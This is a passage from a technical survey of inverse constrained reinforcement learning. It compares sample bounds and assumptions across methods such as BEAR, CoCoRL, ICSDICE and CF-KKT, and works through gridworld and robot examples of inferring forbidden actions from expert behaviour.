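With enough demonstrations, this caution no longer reduces reward on new tasks, provided that the demonstrators are exactly optimal, rewards are linear in the features, and new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' goals. This is because the true safe set is a polyhedron, the best policy for a linear reward is at one of its corners, and each demonstration reveals a corner. If there are at most v corners, log(δ/v)/log(1 − δ/v) demonstrated policies are enough to keep the probability of losing any reward on a new task to at most δ. For 100 corners and δ = 0.05, that is about 15,200 policies.

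A second convergence result covers imperfect demonstrators, who choose better policies with exponentially higher probability, but its bound is far too large to be useful. With 10 features, γ = 0.9 and a rationality parameter of 1, the same calculation gives about 2 × 10⁴⁴ demonstrations. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on either convergence result.

Lindner and colleagues also explain why reward methods are not enough for this task. Some constrained problems have only randomised solutions, like the earlier fork, where the best policy takes the shortcut one time in ten. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, so in these cases any reward that IRL infers can lead to unsafe behaviour. They also prove that there may be no single penalty function that explains two experts with different goals, even if the learner knows both goals. In their gridworld and driving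 experiments, CoCoRL's constraints transferred safely to new tasks, while the IRL-based alternatives often produced unsafe policies.

### Looking for routes that beat the expert in a fixed dataset

Another offline approach still assumes a known reward. In *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) argue that unlimited interaction is unrealistic where collecting data is dangerous or expensive. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) similarly objects to online ICRL, citing unsafe exploration during training and high sample complexity.

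Their method, ICSDICE, uses the same basic inference as BEAR. It looks for superior distributions, which are occupancy measures with higher reward than the expert's. According to Liu and colleagues, who describe the method for hard constraints, each such distribution must give some weight to at least one state-action pair that violates a constraint.

"Distribution correction" means that the method reweights the dataset to resemble a different policy. If 2% of the recorded episodes go through the side door, weighting those episodes 50 times as heavily represents a policy that always uses that door. If their reward is higher than the expert's, the route must include something forbidden. If no recorded episode uses the door, there is nothing to reweight. ICSDICE therefore still has the coverage problem, and its dataset must contain at least the pieces of a better route.

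Even then, a superior distribution shows only that some part of the route is forbidden, not which part. The method favours sparse solutions, in which few pairs carry a cost, and it includes discounting in the distributions. Quan and colleagues report that, in experiments, it recovered constraints more accurately than the other methods they tested and worked in high-dimensional environments. No sample bound for the method seems to exist.

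Bad examples can also take the place of exploration. Liu and colleagues describe an offline method by Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) that infers constraints from demonstrations ranked by preference. The ranking provides information that recordings of a perfect expert never contain. For example, if a recording of a robot crossing the yard ranks below one of it taking the slower route down the corridor, a constraint can explain the ranking but the faster arrival can't.

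### The easier problem where costs are visible

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study how much exploration an agent needs when it doesn't have to infer the constraints. The agent knows the rewards, the costs and the budget, and has to learn only the transition probabilities by acting in the environment.

If the agent may exceed the budget by ε, it needs on the order of

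$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. This matches the lower bound for reinforcement learning without any constraints. If the final policy must not exceed the budget at all, the number rises to H⁵SA/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the difference between the budget and the lowest expected cost of any policy. A small ζ leaves little room for safe policies and makes the problem harder.

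With 200 pairs, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the first bound is about 2 × 10⁷ episodes, or 2 × 10⁸ steps. The main term of BEAR's bound was about 2.5 × 10¹³ samples in the running example, which has a horizon of about the same length. That is more than 100,000 times as many samples as steps in the first bound, but the gap doesn't measure how many extra samples hidden costs require. An agent with visible costs needs only one good policy, while BEAR is supposed to recover every cost function that fits the expert. BEAR's bound also depends on the smallest reward advantage, and its analysis is much looser.

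The second bound doesn't cover hard constraints either. With a budget of zero, no policy can have a cost below the budget, so ζ is 0 and the bound is infinite. In that case, the agent could remove the forbidden actions, since it knows what they are.

The result supports one of the hopes behind BEAR, that an agent that has to travel to each state needs no more samples, in order of magnitude, than one with a generative model. It shows this for constrained problems with visible costs. BEAR's theorem states the same for hidden costs, but its proof has a gap where some states are rarely visited. Such states hardly affect the result of Liu, Li and Yang, because they measure success from the start state.

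### Comparing the guarantees

The bounds below ignore constants and logarithms. Some count episodes and others count single samples, so the numbers they give aren't directly comparable.

| Result | Data access | What it recovers | Bound | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRLO, by Lazzati and colleagues | Fixed expert and behaviour trajectories | Subset and superset of the feasible rewards | H³Z·S_max/ε² trajectories | Behaviour data include the expert's actions |
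| Zhao and colleagues, offline | Fixed data with expert labels | Rewards accurate along one policy | H⁴S²C*/ε² episodes | Data cover that policy |
| Zhao and colleagues, online | Exploration with expert answers | Rewards accurate for all policies | H⁴S²A/ε² episodes | Extremely small ε |
| CoCoRL, by Lindner and colleagues | Safe demonstrations with unknown rewards | Policies that are safe to use | d/(ε²(1−γ)) trajectories per demonstrated policy | Every demonstrated policy is safe |
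| ICSDICE, by Quan and colleagues | Fixed dataset with known reward | Constraints, mainly hard ones | None known | Data contain parts of better routes |
| BEAR, by Yue and colleagues | Exploration with expert answers and known reward | Feasible cost set | σ²SA/((1−γ)²ε²) samples | Nonzero advantages not too small; proof incomplete |
| Liu, Li and Yang | Exploration with known costs | One near-optimal policy | H³SA/ε² episodes | Small violations allowed |

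Only the two rows from Zhao and colleagues are directly comparable. They cover the same task and use the same kind of error, so the difference between C* and A reflects the change in data access. However, the online guarantee covers more policies. IRLO's bound is similar to theirs, but it applies to sets that may be far from the true set.

BEAR's target set permits whatever the expert's behaviour doesn't prove forbidden, whereas CoCoRL permits only what the demonstrations prove safe. Even if both worked perfectly, only a BEAR agent could go into a harmless cupboard that nobody had ever entered. Because their targets differ, comparing how many samples they need would be a poor way to judge which is more efficient.

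PCSE belongs in the same row as BEAR, because the additional term in its bound is infinite as stated.

### Visits and answers

An exploring learner gets both things that demonstrations leave out by visiting states itself and getting answers from the expert. The side door example shows how much each one helps.

Suppose the door opens onto the yard. A learner with recordings of the expert can work out that the route across the yard is faster and must include something forbidden. But it can't tell from the recordings whether the forbidden part is the door or the path from the yard to the bay, because the expert never went into the yard.

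Now the learner asks the expert what to do in the yard. If the expert walks on to the bay, the path has no cost and the door must have one. If the expert turns back, the path must have a cost, because walking on has a positive reward advantage. It is worth 0.81 (0.9²), compared with about 0.43 (0.9⁸) for going back to the corridor. The door then no longer needs a cost, because its advantage is −0.091 when the expert turns back.

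Whether the door or only the path is forbidden doesn't matter for another delivery from the corridor to the bay, because either ban rules out the shortcut. It matters if the next job is to fetch a parcel from the yard, which the robot may do if only the path is forbidden, but not if the door is. The visit therefore reveals that a constraint exists, and the expert's answer mainly helps the robot apply that constraint to other jobs.

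The learner would achieve much less with the expert's answers but no visits. Even if the expert labelled every state in the building, the learner wouldn't know whether the door leads to the yard or the cupboard, so it couldn't calculate the door's reward advantage. A map would replace the visits. Scobee and Sastry's learner has one, so it can compare routes that the expert never took.

The formulas behind BEAR's bound show how much each kind of information reduces the required sampling. The factor 3 + γ in σ is the sum of 2, from errors in the transitions, and 1 + γ, from errors in the expert's policy. At γ = 0.9, the two parts are almost equal. If the learner knew the expert's policy exactly from the start, σ in the running example would fall from 3,519 to 1,809, and the bound on the number of samples by a factor of about 3.8.

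This overstates the effort needed to learn about a deterministic expert, who has to answer only once per state. The answers may still be hard to get, because someone has to be available to give them in states the expert would never have visited.

The published experiments can't show how much of the gain comes from visiting states and how much from seeing the expert's choices there, because all six strategies did both. One could add a learner that has only the recordings, and a second that explores freely but sees the expert's choices only in states on the recorded paths. The difference between these two learners would measure the value of visiting states. The difference between the second learner and the ordinary BEAR learner would measure the value of seeing the expert's choices outside the recorded paths, and moving the goal afterwards would make that difference easier to see.

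## What the guarantees assume, and what happens when it fails

The guarantees for BEAR and PCSE assume that the learner may visit any state, that the number of states is small, that the expert never makes a mistake and answers in every state, and that the learner knows the expert's reward. They also require either a hard constraint or a deterministic expert. Few real tasks meet all these conditions. When some of them fail, learning is only slower, but when others fail, the learner infers wrong constraints that more data will not correct.

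### Breaking the rules in order to learn them

Neither algorithm accounts for harm done during exploration. BEAR's confidence widths depend only on sample counts, so it gives a forbidden cell the same exploration priority as any other cell with the same count.

Violations are hard to avoid because the learner infers constraints from the reward advantage of actions the expert avoids, and it has to find out where those actions lead. In the three-corridor example, suppose corridor B is forbidden and 90% of steps there succeed. The learner can infer the ban only once it is confident that the success rate is above 74%. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 59 steps at 95% confidence, or roughly nine trips through the forbidden corridor.

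PCSE's cost filter prevents violations only after the learner has inferred the constraint, because it limits a policy's estimated cost, not its true cost. Until the learner has evidence of a ban, the inferred cost of B may be zero, so a policy that walks through B every time can pass the filter. The reward filter may even cause violations, since it steers the learner towards routes with high rewards, "where possible constraints lie", as Yue and colleagues put it. The cost filter also can't prevent violations of bans that don't affect the expert's behaviour, since the learner can never infer them.

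A simulator makes these violations harmless. It only needs to reproduce how the environment responds to actions, so it doesn't have to contain the rules. But it has to be accurate wherever a reward advantage is small. If steps in B succeed 80% of the time in the simulator and 70% in the real building, the learner infers a ban that doesn't exist. If the rates are reversed, it misses a real ban.

On a real robot, a supervisor could veto dangerous actions before they happen. Each veto would reveal part of the constraint directly, but neither algorithm uses this information.

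### Learning from safe recordings and predicted violations

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, published in October 2026, uses predictions instead of risky visits. Its method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), needs only the reward function and recordings of an expert who obeys the constraint. It first trains a neural network, f̂, on the recordings to predict the next state. A second network, ĉ(x,u), represents the constraint, and a positive value means that action u is forbidden in state x.

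Part of the evidence comes from the expert's own actions. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are equations that the solution of a constrained optimisation problem normally satisfies. If a small change would earn the expert more reward and the expert doesn't make it, a constraint must be in the way. For each recorded step from x to x′, CF-KKT therefore tries to bring this gradient close to zero:

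$$\nabla_{x,u}\Big[-r(x,u)+\lambda\,\hat c(x,u)+\nu^{\top}\big(\hat f(x,u)-x'\big)\Big]$$

Here λ ≥ 0 measures how strongly the constraint restricts the expert, and ν accounts for the effect on the next state. Other terms in the training loss penalise positive values of ĉ on the expert's data and discourage values far below zero.

The recordings contain no violations, so CF-KKT generates some artificially. It takes 24 consecutive expert steps, adds random noise to the actions and predicts where the altered actions would lead. It then compares the altered version with the expert's original actions, both run through the same model:

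$$\hat A=\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{23}\gamma^h r(x_h,u_h)+\gamma^{24}\hat V(x_{24})\Big]_{\text{altered}}-\Big[\;\cdots\;\Big]_{\text{expert}}$$

V̂ estimates the reward still to come after the last step. If Â is positive, CF-KKT assumes that the altered version breaks the constraint, so CF-KKT raises ĉ along that version.

This assumption is correct if the expert is globally optimal, the predictions are exact and V̂ is the value of the best permitted continuation. If a better version broke no rule, the expert could have followed it for 24 steps, continued in the best permitted way and earned more than it did, so it would not have been optimal. BEAR makes the same inference from a positive reward advantage, but it uses observed outcomes of actions instead of predicted ones.

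The proof shows only that at least one of the 24 steps is forbidden, but the training raises the average of ĉ over all of them. On five simulated robot tasks, between 92% and 100% of the selected versions contained a violation, and between 75% and 100% of their individual states violated the constraint. These rates don't establish that the reward comparison works, because the noise is strong enough to push most actions to their limits, and many altered versions might break the constraint whether or not they earn more. In one of the ant tasks, every selected version broke it at the first step. The violation rate among rejected versions would show how much the comparison contributes, but the paper doesn't report it.

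### How well the predictions work

If only one number in the constraint is unknown, a simpler version of the method can estimate it from a single expert trajectory. For a half-cheetah that must not go further back than −3, it estimated a limit of −2.98, compared with −1.23 for ICSDICE, the offline method that looks for routes better than the expert's. For an ant with the same limit, it estimated −2.05 and ICSDICE estimated −3.99. These errors are almost equal in size, but the simpler version's estimate forbids some safe positions, while ICSDICE's permits some forbidden ones.

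In four two-dimensional mazes with obstacles of unknown shape, CF-KKT's predicted unsafe areas had an average intersection over union of 0.707 with the true ones, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. Each method had to mark the highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe, so this result doesn't test whether either method could determine the size of the forbidden area. When a planner used the learned constraints, the share of time in forbidden areas was 4% to 9% with CF-KKT, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE.

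The robot tasks are harder because the state has between 11 and 27 dimensions. CF-KKT learned the constraint from about 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE also received 200,000 transitions from policies that may have broken it. The table shows the average number of violations in an episode of 1,000 steps, over ten random seeds:

| Robot | What is forbidden | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
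| Ant | Forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Fast movement of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle above 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The improvement is large for the ants and the hopper. For the half-cheetah, it is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The walker still breaks a hard constraint in 7% of its steps.

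CF-KKT needs both sources of evidence. The constraint network rejected every transition in the benchmark's suboptimal dataset when trained on the altered versions alone, and it was too permissive in four of the five tasks when trained on the KKT terms alone. When trained on both, the share of transitions it accepted differed from the correct share by 12 percentage points on average.

The promise of "no unsafe data" applies only to learning the constraint. To evaluate the learned constraint on the robots, the same paper trains policies on the suboptimal dataset after removing the transitions that the constraint rejects. The KKT terms are also approximate. The exact conditions link all steps of a trajectory, but training with them was numerically unstable, so CF-KKT treats each step separately.

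CF-KKT doesn't solve the side door problem either, because a network can't predict what is behind a door that nobody in the recordings opens. Prediction works better for a robot's joints, where similar actions usually have similar effects. CF-KKT therefore depends on smooth dynamics where BEAR would collect data.

### When there are too many states to visit

The sample bounds for BEAR and PCSE grow with the number of state-action pairs because the learner estimates each pair separately. Dividing each position coordinate in the Point Maze into 50 intervals and each velocity into 20 gives a million states. With eight actions in both, the maze then has about 20,000 times as many pairs as a 7×7 gridworld. The ant's state has 27 dimensions, so even ten intervals per dimension would give 10²⁷ states.

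Reinforcement learning often handles large state spaces by assuming structure. In a linear Markov decision process, the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted combinations of d known features, so a learner can generalise to states it has never visited. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this isn't enough for learning feasible reward sets, because even a learner that can query a deterministic expert in any state needs a number of answers that grows with the number of states S. If the learner already knows the expert's policy, the number of exploration episodes no longer depends on S.

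*Reward Compatibility*, the 2025 extension of this work, gives a short proof. Suppose the expert makes a single decision between two actions, and the only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so the first action has reward θ in every state and the second has reward 0. If the expert always chooses the first action, any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If it chooses the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. A learner that has questioned the expert in all states but one still can't tell which set is correct.

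No one seems to have published a corresponding result for costs, but a similar example suggests that the same problem exists. A dial has a million positions, and at each one, pressing a button earns 1 and not pressing earns 0. Under a hard constraint, pressing costs either 1 at every position or 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle from a single exempt position. The sine and cosine of the dial's angle, plus a constant, are enough features to describe all these cost functions. An optimal expert presses the button only at the exempt position, if there is one. A learner that has queried the expert at every position but one, and has never seen it press the button, still doesn't know whether the last position is exempt. If it is, every feasible cost function assigns zero to pressing there, whereas if it isn't, the feasible set includes one that assigns 1.

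### Grading rewards instead of sorting them

The difficulty in the proof comes from treating a reward as either feasible or not, when a single unusual choice among a million can exclude it. Lazzati and colleagues therefore grade each proposed reward r by the quantity that CATY-IRL estimates, the expert's distance from optimal:

$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r)=\max_{\pi}J(\pi,r)-J(\pi^E,r)$$

A value of 0 means that r is in the feasible set, and a larger value means a worse fit to the expert. In the example from the proof, the unusual choice reduces the feasible set from the whole range to θ = 0. But if all states are equally likely, the value for θ = 1 rises only from 0 to 1/S, or one in a million.

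In the paper's example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a bad soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup scores 0.01 on the measure, which is an almost perfect fit. A reward of −1 each for the muffin and the cake and 1 for the soup scores 2. But the measure can't recover preferences that the expert never showed. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, even if the expert hates soup.

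CATY-IRL estimates the best achievable reward from exploration and the expert's reward from recordings, then subtracts one from the other. In a linear Markov decision process, ignoring constants and logarithms in the other quantities, it needs at most

$$\frac{H^5d}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\ \text{exploration episodes and}\ \ \frac{H^3d}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\ \text{expert trajectories}$$

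Neither number depends on S. *Reward Compatibility* extends the method to imperfect experts, with the same rates for estimating the transitions, and to fixed datasets in small environments. For fixed datasets, the bound again grows with S, and it also grows as the least frequent data become rarer. Lazzati and colleagues didn't test CATY-IRL experimentally.

A version for costs would probably need two measures, since a cost function can fail to explain the expert in two ways. What follows is an inference from the reward case, not a published method. One measure is how much reward the expert gives up compared with the best policy that the proposed costs permit, and the other is how far the expert exceeds the budget:

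$$\text{loss}(c)=\max_{\pi:\,J(\pi,c)\le b}J(\pi,r)-J(\pi^E,r),\qquad \text{excess}(c)=\max\{0,\;J(\pi^E,c)-b\}$$

At the fork, where the expert's route is worth 0.729, the shortcut 0.9 and the detour 0.590, a hard constraint with a cost of 1 for each forbidden entrance gives:

| Forbidden | Loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.171 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut and detour | 0 | 0 |
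| Expert's route | 0.171 | 1 |

The measures rule out the first and last proposals but can't distinguish between the other two. A learner that relied only on these measures could forbid everything the expert didn't do and get a perfect score, so it would also need a rule that favours fewer prohibitions. Such a rule is hard to define when there are infinitely many states to forbid.

Under a hard constraint, even a cost of 0.001 on the shortcut forbids it completely, so the loss drops from 0.171 to 0 as soon as the cost is above zero. A learner that tolerates small errors in estimated costs, such as errors up to 0.01, would treat this shortcut as permitted. Requiring every positive cost to be at least 1 would help, although a policy could still stay within that tolerance while taking the shortcut in fewer than 1 run in 100.

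### When the expert makes mistakes

The three conditions that define the feasible cost set hold only if the expert is optimal, and a single careless choice can change the sign of a reward advantage. Suppose the expert's route, one move after the fork, passes a side passage that rejoins it later and adds four moves. When the learner queries the expert there, the expert takes the passage by mistake. Because the learner assumes the expert is deterministic, it doesn't query there again.

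Because of this mistake, the learner values the expert's route at 0.9⁷, or 0.478, instead of 0.729. The detour's reward advantage changes from −0.139 to +0.112, so the learner wrongly infers that the detour is forbidden. It also wrongly infers a ban on going straight past the side passage, because that would be worth 0.81 while the passage is worth only 0.531.

Asking the expert more often corrects the first of these errors. If the expert takes the passage once in ten answers, the estimated value of the expert's route is 0.704 and the detour's advantage is negative again. The second ban disappears too, because the expert now sometimes goes straight on. But asking repeatedly makes a different error more likely, because the expert taking the forbidden shortcut once in a thousand answers is enough to hide the ban on it.

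Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study how to infer rewards when every demonstrator is imperfect. For each demonstrator k, someone has to declare an upper limit η_k on how far that person's behaviour is from optimal. The method keeps only the rewards that respect all the limits:

$$\mathcal R=\bigcap_{k}\Big\{r:\;\max_{\pi}J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_k,r)\le\eta_k\Big\}$$

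Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The true reward always stays in the set if the declared limits are correct, but the method may exclude it if a limit is too low.

Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give under either of two conditions. The simpler condition is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low declared limit. The other needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators together must cover enough of the task that, for every wrong reward, at least one of them would perform worse under it than the declared limit allows.

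One test used a 20×20 gridworld with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In the harder version, each demonstrator knew only one portal. Under the recovered reward, the optimal policy fell short by an average of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the data, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators showed a small language model how to solve arithmetic problems with tools, and each could use only one of the five tools correctly. The learned model ranked the correct solution above a nearly correct one in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

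These results concern rewards, but a declared limit could also make constraint inference more robust. Suppose the careless expert at the fork is known to be within 0.3 of the best permitted policy from every state. The learner can then infer a ban only if a route beats the expert's by more than 0.3. The detour is better by only 0.112 and the straight path by 0.279, so the learner no longer infers the two false bans. The shortcut is better by 0.422, so the learner still infers the real ban. However, the limit also makes the learner less sensitive. If the expert took its usual route, the shortcut would be better by only 0.171, and the learner would miss the real ban.

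This doesn't help when the expert breaks the constraint. Ignoring actions that the expert takes less than 1% of the time isn't enough, because an expert who takes the shortcut that rarely might be careless under a hard constraint or optimal under a soft one with a budget of 0.01. The learner can tell these cases apart only if it knows the budget, as Yue and colleagues assume it does.

### When the assumed reward is wrong

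Yue and colleagues bound the error in the inferred costs by comparing the true problem with an estimated one that has the same reward. The bound therefore doesn't account for errors in the reward, and more samples can't reduce those errors.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal over a carpet at step 3, for a discounted reward of 0.729, or over tiles at step 4, for 0.656. Crossing the carpet drains the battery, which lowers the carpet route's value to the expert, measured from the start, by 0.1 to 0.629. The expert therefore takes the tiles. The learner's reward function leaves out the battery, so the learner calculates that the carpet is better by 0.073 and infers from the expert's choice that the carpet is forbidden.

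More data only make the learner more certain of this false constraint. If the tiles are closed for cleaning, the robot won't deliver anything, although crossing the carpet would still be worth 0.629. Conversely, if the carpet is forbidden but the learner wrongly believes that crossing it drains the battery, the advantage is −0.027 and the learner misses the ban.

Even a small error in the assumed reward can cancel the shortcut's advantage of 0.171. With γ = 0.9, an error of up to 0.01 per step can shift each value by up to 0.1 and each advantage by up to 0.2.

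CF-KKT's robot experiments include a related test that replaces the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it. Violations per episode rose from 15.3 to 89.4 for the ant with restricted joints and from 54.3 to 133.5 for the half-cheetah. Training the network to match the reward's gradients as well reduced violations to 67.0 and 51.1, respectively. But this correction requires the true gradients, and the network itself learned from true reward values. The test therefore measures sensitivity to small approximation errors and doesn't show what happens when the reward function leaves something out.

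CoCoRL avoids the problem because it doesn't need to know the reward, but it permits only what safe demonstrations support. Another option is to watch the expert pursue a second goal. If the tiled route reaches that goal only at step 13, it is worth 0.254, while the route across the carpet is still worth 0.629. An expert who only wants to save the battery will now cross the carpet, while one who is forbidden to cross it will keep to the tiles.

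### When the expert can't answer

BEAR and PCSE record an expert choice at every visit, which is easy if the expert is another program. In the Point Maze, however, an episode can have 500 steps, so a person who needs five seconds per answer would spend about 42 minutes on one episode. In a small gridworld, the learner could store the answers of a deterministic expert and ask only once per cell, but in a continuous environment almost every state is new.

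Some queries to the expert also have no answer, because the expert's policy is undefined in states where every action violates the constraint. Yue and colleagues point this out and exclude such states from their theory. A learner that explores freely can still end up in one, for example in the middle of a forbidden ward where even turning back means another step inside. Their algorithms don't specify what to do there. The lack of a permitted action would be strong evidence of a constraint, but the learner has no way to record it.

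A compatibility measure for costs would avoid these questions, since it needs only the expert's average reward and cost, which a learner can estimate from recordings. The learner would still have to explore the environment to find better routes. The measure would also evaluate the expert only from the start state, so it would miss bans that affect the expert's choices only in places the expert doesn't normally go.
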